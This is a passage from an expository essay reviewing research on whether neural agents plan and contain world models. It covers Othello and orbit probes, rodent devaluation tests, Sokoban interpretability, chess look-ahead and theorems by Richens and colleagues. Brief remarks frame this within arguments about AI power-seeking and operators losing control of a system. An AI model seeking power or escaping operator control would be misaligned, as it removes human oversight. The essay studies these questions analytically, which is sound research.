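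They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

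The comparison may be somewhat unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so its positions reveal little about its mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. But this doesn't explain the poor results within our solar system, where each planet's mass is constant and the force on it varies only with its distance and direction from the sun. The network could work out both from the positions.

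Othello gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on 20 million games, then taught them to answer new yes-or-no questions whose answers depended only on the board. The transformer, the type of network used in GPT models, scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had not helped the trained one use the board to answer the new questions.

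When networks had to reconstruct the whole board, they often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such a network often recovers "enough of" the board to predict the next move. MuZero's hidden states were similarly selective in what they represented.

This result is compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT. The edits showed that a network used its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, while the later tests measured whether further training on a new question would make use of that representation. Information may be present and used for one purpose without being readily available for others, which would limit a planner given new goals.

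*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the cause of the failure on orbits as unclear and investigates it in the same setting. The failure may not occur in every kind of network. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) explores the related idea that the statistics a network needs for prediction shape the representation it forms.

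### Is a patchy model close enough?

On ordinary trips, the shortest-route network easily meets Carlsmith's "close enough" standard. Anyone who assumes it has a map of Manhattan and wants to reach the destination quickly will predict its route correctly 97% of the time.

The network fails the stricter version of the standard, which includes unfamiliar situations. A driver with a map would find another way when given a detour, but this network usually produces an impossible route. Assuming that it has a map was useful only because the test trips resembled the training trips.

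The random-walk network is a harder case. It fails the compression test for half of all states and its map contains impossible streets, yet it recovers from detours so well that a model of the city is still a good basis for predicting its behavior. Similarly, someone who has lived in a city for years may draw a map with streets at the wrong angles and still get around a closed road easily. Requiring perfect coherence would exclude people as well as machines, and Carlsmith explicitly wanted a standard that people meet.

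A patchy model can therefore be close enough if its errors rarely affect the choices in question, but this is hard to know in advance. A coherent model that succeeds on one set of detours is likely to succeed on others, because the same map underlies all of them, whereas a patchy model needs a separate test for each new kind of detour.

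## Can a policy trained without a model meet the requirement?

The agent with a table of stored values is model-free in how it chooses actions. Researchers also call a *training method* model-free if it adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns, without giving it a model to plan with. A policy can be model-free in one sense but not the other. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, and in some tasks looking ahead earns more than habit does, so a network could develop something like a search in its weights without anyone designing it. Conversely, Dreamer's policy trains inside a model but then acts without comparing futures.

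Knowing how engineers trained a system therefore doesn't settle whether it plans. The evidence has to come from how the system behaves when something changes, or from what happens inside it.

### A test from animal psychology

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food or out of habit. As long as it wants the food, both explanations predict the same behaviour. Psychologists tell them apart by changing how much the rat wants the food and then watching what it does before it can learn anything new from pressing.

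*Investigating habits* describes an early *devaluation* test by Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for food, and Adams then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Back at the lever, where pressing now produced nothing, animals with only moderate training pressed less. Pressing had never given them food they disliked, so they must have combined the knowledge that pressing produces this food with the knowledge that the food is now bad. In a milder version in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice filled up for 45 minutes on either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Briefly trained mice pressed less after the earned flavour than after the other, which fullness alone can't explain.

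A second test, *contingency degradation*, changes the action's effect but leaves the food as desirable as before. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, the experimenter starts giving the animal food whether or not it presses, and the animal presses less. The planner with two routes would pass both tests if it were told what had changed, while the agent with a table of stored values would fail both.

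Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this reasoning into a general standard in 1990. They held that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they defended the standard and described a pigeon that fails it. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pecking died away, so food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. In the terms used for the server logs, the pigeon could predict food from the signal but could not predict the effect of its own intervention.

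Failing a devaluation test is weaker evidence than it seems that an animal doesn't know what its actions do. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that have learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. If the experimenter makes them thirsty instead, their behaviour changes only if they have previously tasted the solution and the alternative food while thirsty. A rat without that experience doesn't know what the solution is worth to it now, so it would fail the test even though it may know what the lever does.

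The result can also change with practice. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after 31, which fits the familiar pattern of an action becoming a habit. However, they also failed to respond after two or eight sessions. The test therefore measures one behaviour at one stage of training. A neural network might likewise look ahead in some situations and act from habit in others.

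### Halfway between a table and a model

The *successor representation*, a method from reinforcement learning, passes one of the two tests and fails the other. For each action, the agent stores how often it expects to visit each later state if it keeps behaving as usual. It multiplies each of these numbers by what that state is currently worth and adds up the results.

In the example of the two routes, the entry for A would be 0.5 for the goal, and the entry for B would be 0.9 for the halfway state and 0.72 for the goal. If someone tells the agent that only the halfway state matters now, it can immediately calculate that B is worth 0.9 and A nothing. But if C drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the stored 0.72 does not change, and the agent keeps choosing B until it has relearned the entry. The agent can therefore adjust immediately to a change in what outcomes are worth, but not to a change in what leads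 to them. A test that used only devaluation would not distinguish it from a full planner.

Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used model-free training to produce choices that looked model-based. They trained a network with a memory on many related tasks, then fixed its weights, so that it could adapt only through what it remembered. One task had two stages. Suppose that going left usually leads to room 1 and going right usually leads to room 2, but this time the agent goes left, ends up in room 2, and gets a reward there. An agent that simply repeats rewarded actions will go left again. One that uses the layout will go right, because right usually leads to room 2. The trained network chose as if it used the layout.

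This kind of training, often called *meta-learning*, can thus create a policy that adapts without further training. But the task is so small that a short rule would produce the same choices. The rule is to go the same way again if a usual passage led to a reward or an unusual one didn't, and otherwise to switch. Such shortcuts are less plausible in a harder task.

### Sokoban: behaviour that looks like planning

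In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target square. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a model-free method to train a network called DRC on this puzzle. DRC has a memory laid out like the board, and in its standard form it runs three layers three times before every move. It has no separate component for predicting the next board. Guez and colleagues looked for three outward signs of planning and deliberately set aside the question of what went on inside the network. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think.

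After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of levels it hadn't trained on. I2A, which is designed to simulate the future, solved 84% under the same conditions. But an ordinary image-processing network solved 92%, so a high score on these levels isn't strong evidence of planning.

The other results are harder to explain as simple pattern-matching. DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues limited training to 10,000 levels, DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version of the network. They also made DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler network with a memory gained nothing. Nothing on the board changes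 while the agent waits, so the improvement must come from the extra computation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which studied the same design, found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones.

### Reading and editing the plan

Good behaviour might still come from many learned rules of thumb, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their definition keeps the core of the usual one but does not require a separate world model.

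Bush and colleagues first used linear probes on the agent's memory at a single square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both depend on what the agent does later, so a successful probe picks up information about the agent's future and not just the present board. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets.

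They then watched these routes form. Several parts of a route grew at once, some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plan steadily came closer to what it later did.

To check that the plan influenced the agent's behaviour, they designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's memory. At squares on the short route they added the pattern for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the direction that leads along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent went on to solve the whole level by the longer route. They tried this on 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals:

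| What the edit redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, so the comparison with them is essential, but the difference is still large, particularly in the last layer. This agent differs from Agent 2 at the fork, which could work out the right plan but then did not act on it.

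Bush and colleagues had strong evidence that the agent forms plans and follows them, but their evidence that it *evaluates* plans came mostly from striking examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled in part of the mechanism by examining the weights. They found parts of the memory that each represent a direction, which they call path channels. If the "right" channel is active at a square, a box at that square will go right.

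Small sets of weights connect these channels and encode how each action changes a position. A push to the right moves the box one square right, so the weights extend the path by activating the next square in that direction. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing into them. When a path hits a dead end, the same weights carry the negative values back along it, erasing its last few steps and letting another route replace it.

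When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The agent had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied the path-growing weights by 1.4. They found similar weights in four other networks that they trained separately.

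Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model. That seems right, although the model is narrow and is mixed up with the search that uses it. It predicts where a push will send a box and where the box can't go, and these predictions affect which route the agent chooses. Bush and colleagues also saw the agent revise its plans when walls appeared or vanished partway through a level, which resembles the contingency test. A devaluation test would be harder to run because the agent's only input is the board, so an experimenter has no way to signal that one of the targets has become worthless.

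### Two lessons from chess

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. They copied parts of its internal activity from a run on one position into a run on another and measured how much each part affected the chosen move. Activity at squares where pieces would land later in the correct sequence of moves had an unusually large effect. The network was therefore using information about future moves to choose the current one.

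Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on puzzles the network "forgets" and concludes that look-ahead runs normally on them, but learned priors then override it. In Carlsmith's terms, such a network has the capability to plan, but its behaviour in those positions isn't planning-driven.

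Ruoss and colleagues are often cited for the opposite lesson, that strong play in a game that seems to demand foresight doesn't show that the player looks ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), they trained a network to approximate a strong chess engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) sums up the result as grandmaster-level strength without search.

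But "without search" means only that no program steps through future positions and uses the network to assess them. A network may still look ahead internally between receiving a position and producing a move, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead there. The chess results are also weaker evidence about model-free training than the Sokoban results, because a model helped produce the training data, even if the finished network doesn't use one. AlphaZero's method trains a network on the results of searches that use the exact rules, and Ruoss and colleagues distilled an engine that searches.

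### Planning in words

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes, although it learned mainly by predicting the next word, which doesn't obviously require planning. When the model had to follow a line of verse ending in "grab it", internal features for the word "rabbit" became active before it started the next line, and the line then led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they inserted features for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". As in the Sokoban edits, changing a represented endpoint changed the steps towards it. The endpoint here was only a word in the model's own text, but Carlsmith doesn't require plans to concern the outside world.

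Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write at length before they answer, can predict the results of their actions in that writing. A coding agent might write, "If I delete this file, the build will fail, so I'll copy it first." If the agent then copies the file because of that prediction, it has evaluated a plan by its consequences, without needing a separate component to do so. But the agent might have copied the file whatever it had predicted. A researcher could check by replacing the prediction with "the build doesn't use this file" and seeing whether the agent now deletes the file without copying it first.

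Some researchers argue that reasoning of this kind counts as planning only if it explicitly models future states. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *SimuRA* that ordinary written reasoning proceeds word by word, with no mechanism for simulating and comparing alternative futures. They grant that reasoning models show "traces of emergent planning", but expect them to remain prone to short-sighted choices and accumulating errors. Their web-browsing agent has one module that proposes actions, another that predicts in words what each action would lead to, and a third that scores the predictions against the goal. All the modules are the same language model, GPT-4o, with different instructions.

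In *SiRA*, the project's page under its later name, Deng, Hou and colleagues compare this agent with a matched one that reacts without simulating. On flight searches with several constraints, the simulating agent succeeded 32.2% of the time and the reactive agent 14.4%. Using the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini as planners gave only 1.1% and 3.3%. The simulating agent's advantage was smaller on questions that required combining information from several pages (29.8% against 20.2%) and on 100 general web tasks (23% against 19%). The experiments date from 2024, so the two reasoning models' poor scores are weak evidence about their successors. The simulating agent looked only one step ahead. If the reactive agent took the first action that came up, as Deng and colleagues say typical reactive agents do, part of the gain may come from considering several candidate actions rather than from the forecasts.

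A later paper, *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026), separates these ingredients better. The team trained language models to decide at each turn whether a plan was needed, and to write plans that alternate proposed actions with predicted states. In one comparison, they trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model for 400 steps of reinforcement learning, one with this structure and one with unrestricted reasoning. The unrestricted copy's reasoning kept getting longer, but its success rate peaked at step 200 and then fell. By the end it solved 47.6% of tasks, while the structured copy solved 56.2% using about a third fewer tokens.

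It is less clear that predicted states made the difference. Deng and colleagues trained versions of a larger model on plans with one component removed. Without the structure of actions and predicted states, the model's score before reinforcement learning fell only from 66.6% to 65.2%, or about 14 answers over the 990 test runs. Without free-form reasoning, it fell to 46.8%. But they replaced the structure with ordinary text, which could still include predictions. The experiment therefore tested a format for predictions more than prediction itself, and they did not separately measure whether the predicted states came true.

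*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) offers better evidence that comparing futures helps. It compares an agent trained to imagine a single course of events with one trained on the same examples to branch into alternatives. On Sokoban levels with tempting wrong moves, branching raised success from 34% to 39% with three boxes, and from 22% to 32% with four. In a version of Pac-Man, the single-future agent went for the nearest food while the ghost was still far away, then turned towards the rest of the food and could no longer escape.

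The predictions a system writes out can still be wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) discusses driving systems whose internal reasoning alternates between possible manoeuvres and their predicted results, and warns that such reasoning becomes "structured hallucination" when the model is badly calibrated. A system that acted on this reasoning would still be planning, even though it would plan badly.

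### The enormous lookup table

These studies differ on what counts as planning. Guez and colleagues judge it by behaviour, and doubt that a definition should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Bush and colleagues require the agent to evaluate consequences internally, by any method. Carlsmith treats resemblance to human planning as a matter of degree.

A much larger version of the delivery robot's table helps to separate these views. It would list the best move for every possible Sokoban board, and an agent would only look up the current board and make the listed move. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine in 1981 to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Even for 8-by-8 boards with four boxes, the table would need more than 10²⁹ entries, if every square without a box, a target or the player can be either wall or floor.

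The table plays perfectly, so a strict behaviourist should say it plans. Yet it would fail two of the three tests that Guez and colleagues used. It can't learn from a small sample of levels, since it needs an entry for each board, and it gains nothing from extra thinking time. These tests concern how a system finds good moves, so they are less purely behavioural than they seem. The table would also fail a devaluation test unless it had another full set of entries for the new objective.

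If planning requires internal evaluation, the table doesn't plan, however well it plays. Most people would probably agree that it doesn't. Whoever filled in the table had to work out the consequences of the moves, but the table only stores the results. The drawback of this view is that two robots could behave identically in every situation while only one of them met the definition. The difference between them wouldn't matter for Carlsmith's purposes.

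If planning is a matter of degree, we need a way to measure it. We could count the boards a system can solve, in which case the table beats every real system, or the changes it can handle that nobody prepared it for, in which case the table comes last. The second measure better fits Carlsmith's concern with unfamiliar opportunities. DRC does fairly well on it, since it handled extra boxes and moving walls.

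In practice, the table's size makes the disagreement less important. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied had trained on 250 million moves, so it can have seen only a tiny fraction of the possible boards, yet it solves new ones. It must be working something out, but it could be applying general rules of thumb rather than predicting consequences, which is why the probes and edits were needed.

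Those experiments found that DRC predicts where boxes will go and that these predictions guide its moves. It therefore has a good claim to meet Carlsmith's clause within a world of walls and boxes, although its training never supplied a model. Developers who want to avoid building a planner can't rely on model-free training alone.

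## Does general competence prove that a world model is present?

Researchers had to examine DRC's weights to find a transition model in it. Richens and colleagues instead argue from competence alone. They prove that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment responds to its actions, whatever its design or training. Their proof also gives a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices.

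### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. The two-route example breaks one of these conditions, because an agent that fails there can't recover. It would satisfy them if the agent could return to the start from the goal and from every failure.

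Richens and colleagues build goals out of sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies certain states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal may require several sub-goals in order, or offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

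The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy reaches a goal 72% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must reach it at least 54% of the time. An agent with δ = 0 may still fail often if its goals are hard.

The theorem says that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

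|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### Finding the point where the agent switches

Suppose C works with probability 0.8, and an observer who doesn't know this wants to infer it from the agent's choices. The observer gives the agent a goal with two options. In both, the agent must go to the halfway state and take C ten times, returning after each attempt. If the agent's first action is A, it succeeds only if C works at most k times. If its first action is B, it succeeds only if C works more than k times.

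The agent can't influence how often C works, so it should choose the more likely option:

| k | C works at most k times | C works more than k times | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | B |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | B |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | A |

The observer tries each value of k in turn and notes the first value at which the agent chooses A. A perfect agent switches at k = 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10 = 0.8. If C worked only 40% of the time, the agent would switch at k = 4. The observer needs to see only the agent's first action each time, not the ten attempts.

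An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 8 it may still choose B, because 38% is more than half of 62%. But it can't switch early at k = 7, because 32% is less than half of 68%. The observer's estimate will be either 0.8 or 0.9.

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. In N attempts, the expected number of successes is NP, with a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). Richens and colleagues show that the agent must switch within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of NP. Dividing by N gives the error in the estimated probability. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, taking the action in the right state and then seeing the required result. The first action adds one more, so N attempts require a goal of depth n = 2N + 1.

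### How accurate must the model be?

At depth 51, which allows 25 attempts, a perfect agent's estimate of a transition with P = 0.5 can be off by at most 0.10. With δ = 0.5, this limit rises only to 0.14. The limit shrinks with the square root of the depth, so halving it requires goals about four times as deep.

The error bound is less informative for rare transitions. For P = 0.01, a perfect agent at depth 51 has an error of at most 0.02, which is small in absolute terms but twice the probability itself. With 25 attempts, there is a 78% chance that such a transition never happens, so the agent should bet that it won't. It should make the same bet if the transition is impossible, so an observer can't distinguish the two cases from these bets. To guarantee an error of no more than half the probability, the agent would have to be perfect up to depth 793. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee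 that an agent that is very competent at goals of moderate depth knows about unlikely events, including unlikely opportunities to gain power.

Richens and colleagues also point out that great depth can make up for a high failure rate. Even with δ = 0.99, the error for P = 0.5 is at most 0.10 if the agent maintains that failure rate up to depth 5,001.

### Immediate goals and single destinations

An agent that has only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. Suppose a robot has to open a door at its next step by pressing a red or a green button. It only needs to know which button works more often, not whether that button works 90% of the time or 9%.

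In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all goals of this kind does not let us narrow down any transition probability. They consider an environment where every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with every possible value of the probability.

Such an agent may still have a model. The robot might compare 90% with 60% before pressing green, and Carlsmith allows that a system may plan in order to choose just one action. But someone who sees only the robot's good choices can't conclude that it makes this comparison.

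Neither theorem covers single goals that take many steps to reach, such as driving to an address across town. "Eventually reach this address" has a depth of 1, so the first theorem guarantees nothing, and it isn't an immediate goal, so the second doesn't apply either. Reaching a destination in Manhattan is a goal of this kind, and the network that learned shortest routes there reached many destinations without a coherent map. Competence across many destinations is therefore weaker evidence of a model than the competence the first theorem requires.

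### A test with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents first moved at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. Each agent learned a model from this experience and used it to plan. The researchers then used the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

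At every level of experience and every goal depth, the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the more experienced agents. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
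| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth of the goals beyond about 50 made little difference. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. There were 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent with 10,000 steps of experience had tried each one about 100 times on average. If an action has five equally likely outcomes, estimates of their probabilities from 100 tries will be off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error the procedure found.

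However, these agents had explicit models from the start. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, even if the agent is far from perfect. It doesn't test whether capable model-free agents have models too, so the theorem is the only support for that claim.

Nayebi provides a theorem for agents like these, which do well on average but fail completely at some goals. It bounds the average error in the recovered probabilities in terms of the agent's average failure rate over bets on every transition. This guarantee is weaker because an agent with a good average may be completely wrong about a few transitions. If the average failure rate is 2%, the bound on the average error stays above 0.02 however deep the goals are, whereas the original bound approaches zero as goals get deeper.

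### Random choices, hidden states and simpler bets

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide every bet will choose the better option half the time, so it always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but an observer can learn nothing about the environment from its choices. When δ is below one half, the agent must favour the better option whenever the two are far enough apart, and an observer who knows its probabilities of choosing each one can find roughly where its preference changes.

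Allowing the agent to choose at random loosens the bound. For P = 0.5 and 25 attempts, the estimate from a perfect agent may be off by up to 0.18 instead of 0.10. With δ = 0.4, the limit is 0.28 instead of 0.13.

Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. Once the agent has placed its bet, it can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, without knowing when it has done so. It only has to know which outcome is more likely.

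This version still defines success by the true state of the environment. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could perform perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities. Nayebi points out that different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour, so we generally can't tell from low regret which one is at work. He proves instead that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to sufficiently different predictions about future observations. This seems closer to what we could expect of a real agent, whose training can usually reward only observable results.

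Cifuentes's third extension requires the agent to be competent at fewer goals, each of which offers a choice between just two sequences. For C, the observer might ask the agent to choose between one failure and a run of s successes. C fails with probability 0.2, and the chance of seven successes in a row is about 0.21, so a perfect agent chooses the run when s = 7. The chance of eight in a row is about 0.17, so it chooses the failure when s = 8. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that C works with a probability between 0.797 and 0.812. Richens and colleagues had used choices of this kind in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, faster than in the original bound.

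Nayebi also cites two other extensions from 2026, by Khetarpal and colleagues and by Harwood and colleagues, which concern fully observed environments.

### Can an agent be competent everywhere?

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether the competence condition is realistic. They consider agents that choose actions based only on the current state and the goal. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent of this kind exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

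Small shortcomings compound over a long sequence of sub-goals. An agent that completes one sub-goal at 99% of the best possible rate will complete 100 similar ones in a row at only 37% of the best rate, and 500 at less than 1%. An imperfect agent of this kind can't maintain any fixed failure rate at every depth, which limits the argument that great depth makes up for a high failure rate. The 2025 theorem still holds for whatever depth the agent can manage.

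Lu and colleagues therefore test competence one transition at a time. If an agent does well on bets about a particular transition, its choices accurately reveal that transition's probability, even if its model of the rest of the environment is poor. In their experiment, the new error bound at depth 100 was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original. But their method for deciding which transitions pass requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it is more useful for checking an agent's world model than for learning about an environment nobody has measured.

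An agent in a maze with 625 states illustrates the difference. It reliably collected a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the test. When it had to fetch a pen and write on paper at transitions that had failed, it behaved erratically and often went in loops. Similarly, real agents may well have accurate models of the parts of the world that matter for their usual tasks and poor models of the rest.

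Lu and colleagues also prove that inferring a world model from an incompetent agent's behaviour can produce a false one. The agent with a table of stored values keeps choosing B after C's success rate has fallen to 40%. That choice would be sensible if C still worked 80% of the time, so an observer who assumed that the agent was competent would draw the wrong conclusion about C.

### Two older theorems

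In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what became known as the good regulator theorem, under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues argue that the 1970 proof shows much less than the 2025 theorem, although the title suggests the same result. Under several strong assumptions, the proof shows that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby call this policy a model of the environment.

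A policy of this kind may contain no predictions. A guard whose task is to keep a gate shut can lean against it all day, whatever happens on the other side. His policy is deterministic and works perfectly, but nobody could use it to predict who will try the gate next. Nayebi connects this weakness with immediate goals, for which a constant policy may be enough. A constant policy would fail if the guard had to let some people through and keep others out in a particular order.

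Leonard Savage's representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the agent behaves *as if* it had definite beliefs and maximised its expected utility according to them. But the theorem doesn't require those beliefs to be true. If a gambler consistently bets as if a fair coin landed heads 90% of the time, the theorem would attribute to him a belief of 0.9 in heads, even though the actual probability is 0.5. Richens and colleagues add that one can even assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, although acting at random doesn't require a model.

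Their own theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment. An agent that consistently bet as if C worked 40% of the time would lose too often to meet this condition. They also consider an agent that only has to do well according to its own model. In that case, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

This second version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is what we wanted to find out. It might seem to fit Carlsmith's clause better, since the traveller who drives to the wrong airport is still planning on the basis of a model.

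### Knowledge in the policy and its use

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the theorem at a conference as *General agents need world models*. The current version, which adds Alexis Bellot as an author, replaces "need" with "contain". "Contain" describes the result better, because the theorem is about information that an observer can extract from the policy. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

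An agent would meet the competence condition perfectly if it followed a version of the enormous Sokoban table that listed the best action for every history and every goal up to a certain depth. An observer could query the agent at each value of k, see that its choice switches at 8, and conclude that C works about 80% of the time. By the theorem's standard, the table therefore contains a world model, although the agent never predicts anything.

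This may not matter much under Carlsmith's "close enough" standard, since we could predict the agent's behaviour well by assuming that it plans with an accurate model. But most of that predictability follows from the competence condition itself, which requires the agent to do well at every goal up to a certain depth. The theorem adds that the agent's choices must reflect accurate information about the environment.

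The theorem also doesn't cover changes in the environment, because it assumes fixed transition probabilities. An agent that is competent in the theorem's sense, such as the one with the lookup table, can therefore adapt to a new goal and still fail to respond to new information about consequences. The 2024 theorem on causal models covers such changes in the environment, but it applies only to agents that can already cope with them.

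Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem supports this conclusion, for the environments it covers, in the sense that a general agent must learn how its environment works. The theorem doesn't show that developers must build a separate model or train the agent to make predictions. Model-free training might still be the easiest way to produce an agent whose policy contains the necessary information.

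It is unclear whether these results apply to existing agents, because the competence condition is demanding and the experiments in these papers used small artificial environments. An agent that books flights deals with websites, payment systems and other people, and sees only a small part of their state. Its developers might test whether it buys the right ticket, but they are unlikely to ask it to choose between "the payment fails at most three times in 25 attempts" and "the payment fails more than three times". Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be enough to prove that a model is present. They may be right, but it doesn't follow that ordinary tests of usefulness would be enough.

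The number of questions would also be a problem in larger environments. The procedure has to ask a series of questions about each combination of state, action and next state. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations, and one with a million states and ten actions would have ten trillion. Richens and colleagues call for methods that work on a larger scale.

The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is harder to meet in the real world, where some actions are irreversible. An agent can't delete the only copy of a file repeatedly, or return to the moment before its operators lost control of a system. The proof relies on repeated attempts, so it doesn't cover actions that an agent can take only once, including some of the most important actions in arguments about power.

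## Does an agent that calls a simulator or runs code have a world model?

Before upgrading a company's database, an agent may be able to test the upgrade on a copy or ask a language model what the upgrade would do. In both cases the forecast comes from outside the network that chooses the agent's actions, so it isn't obvious whether the agent has a world model or only has access to one.

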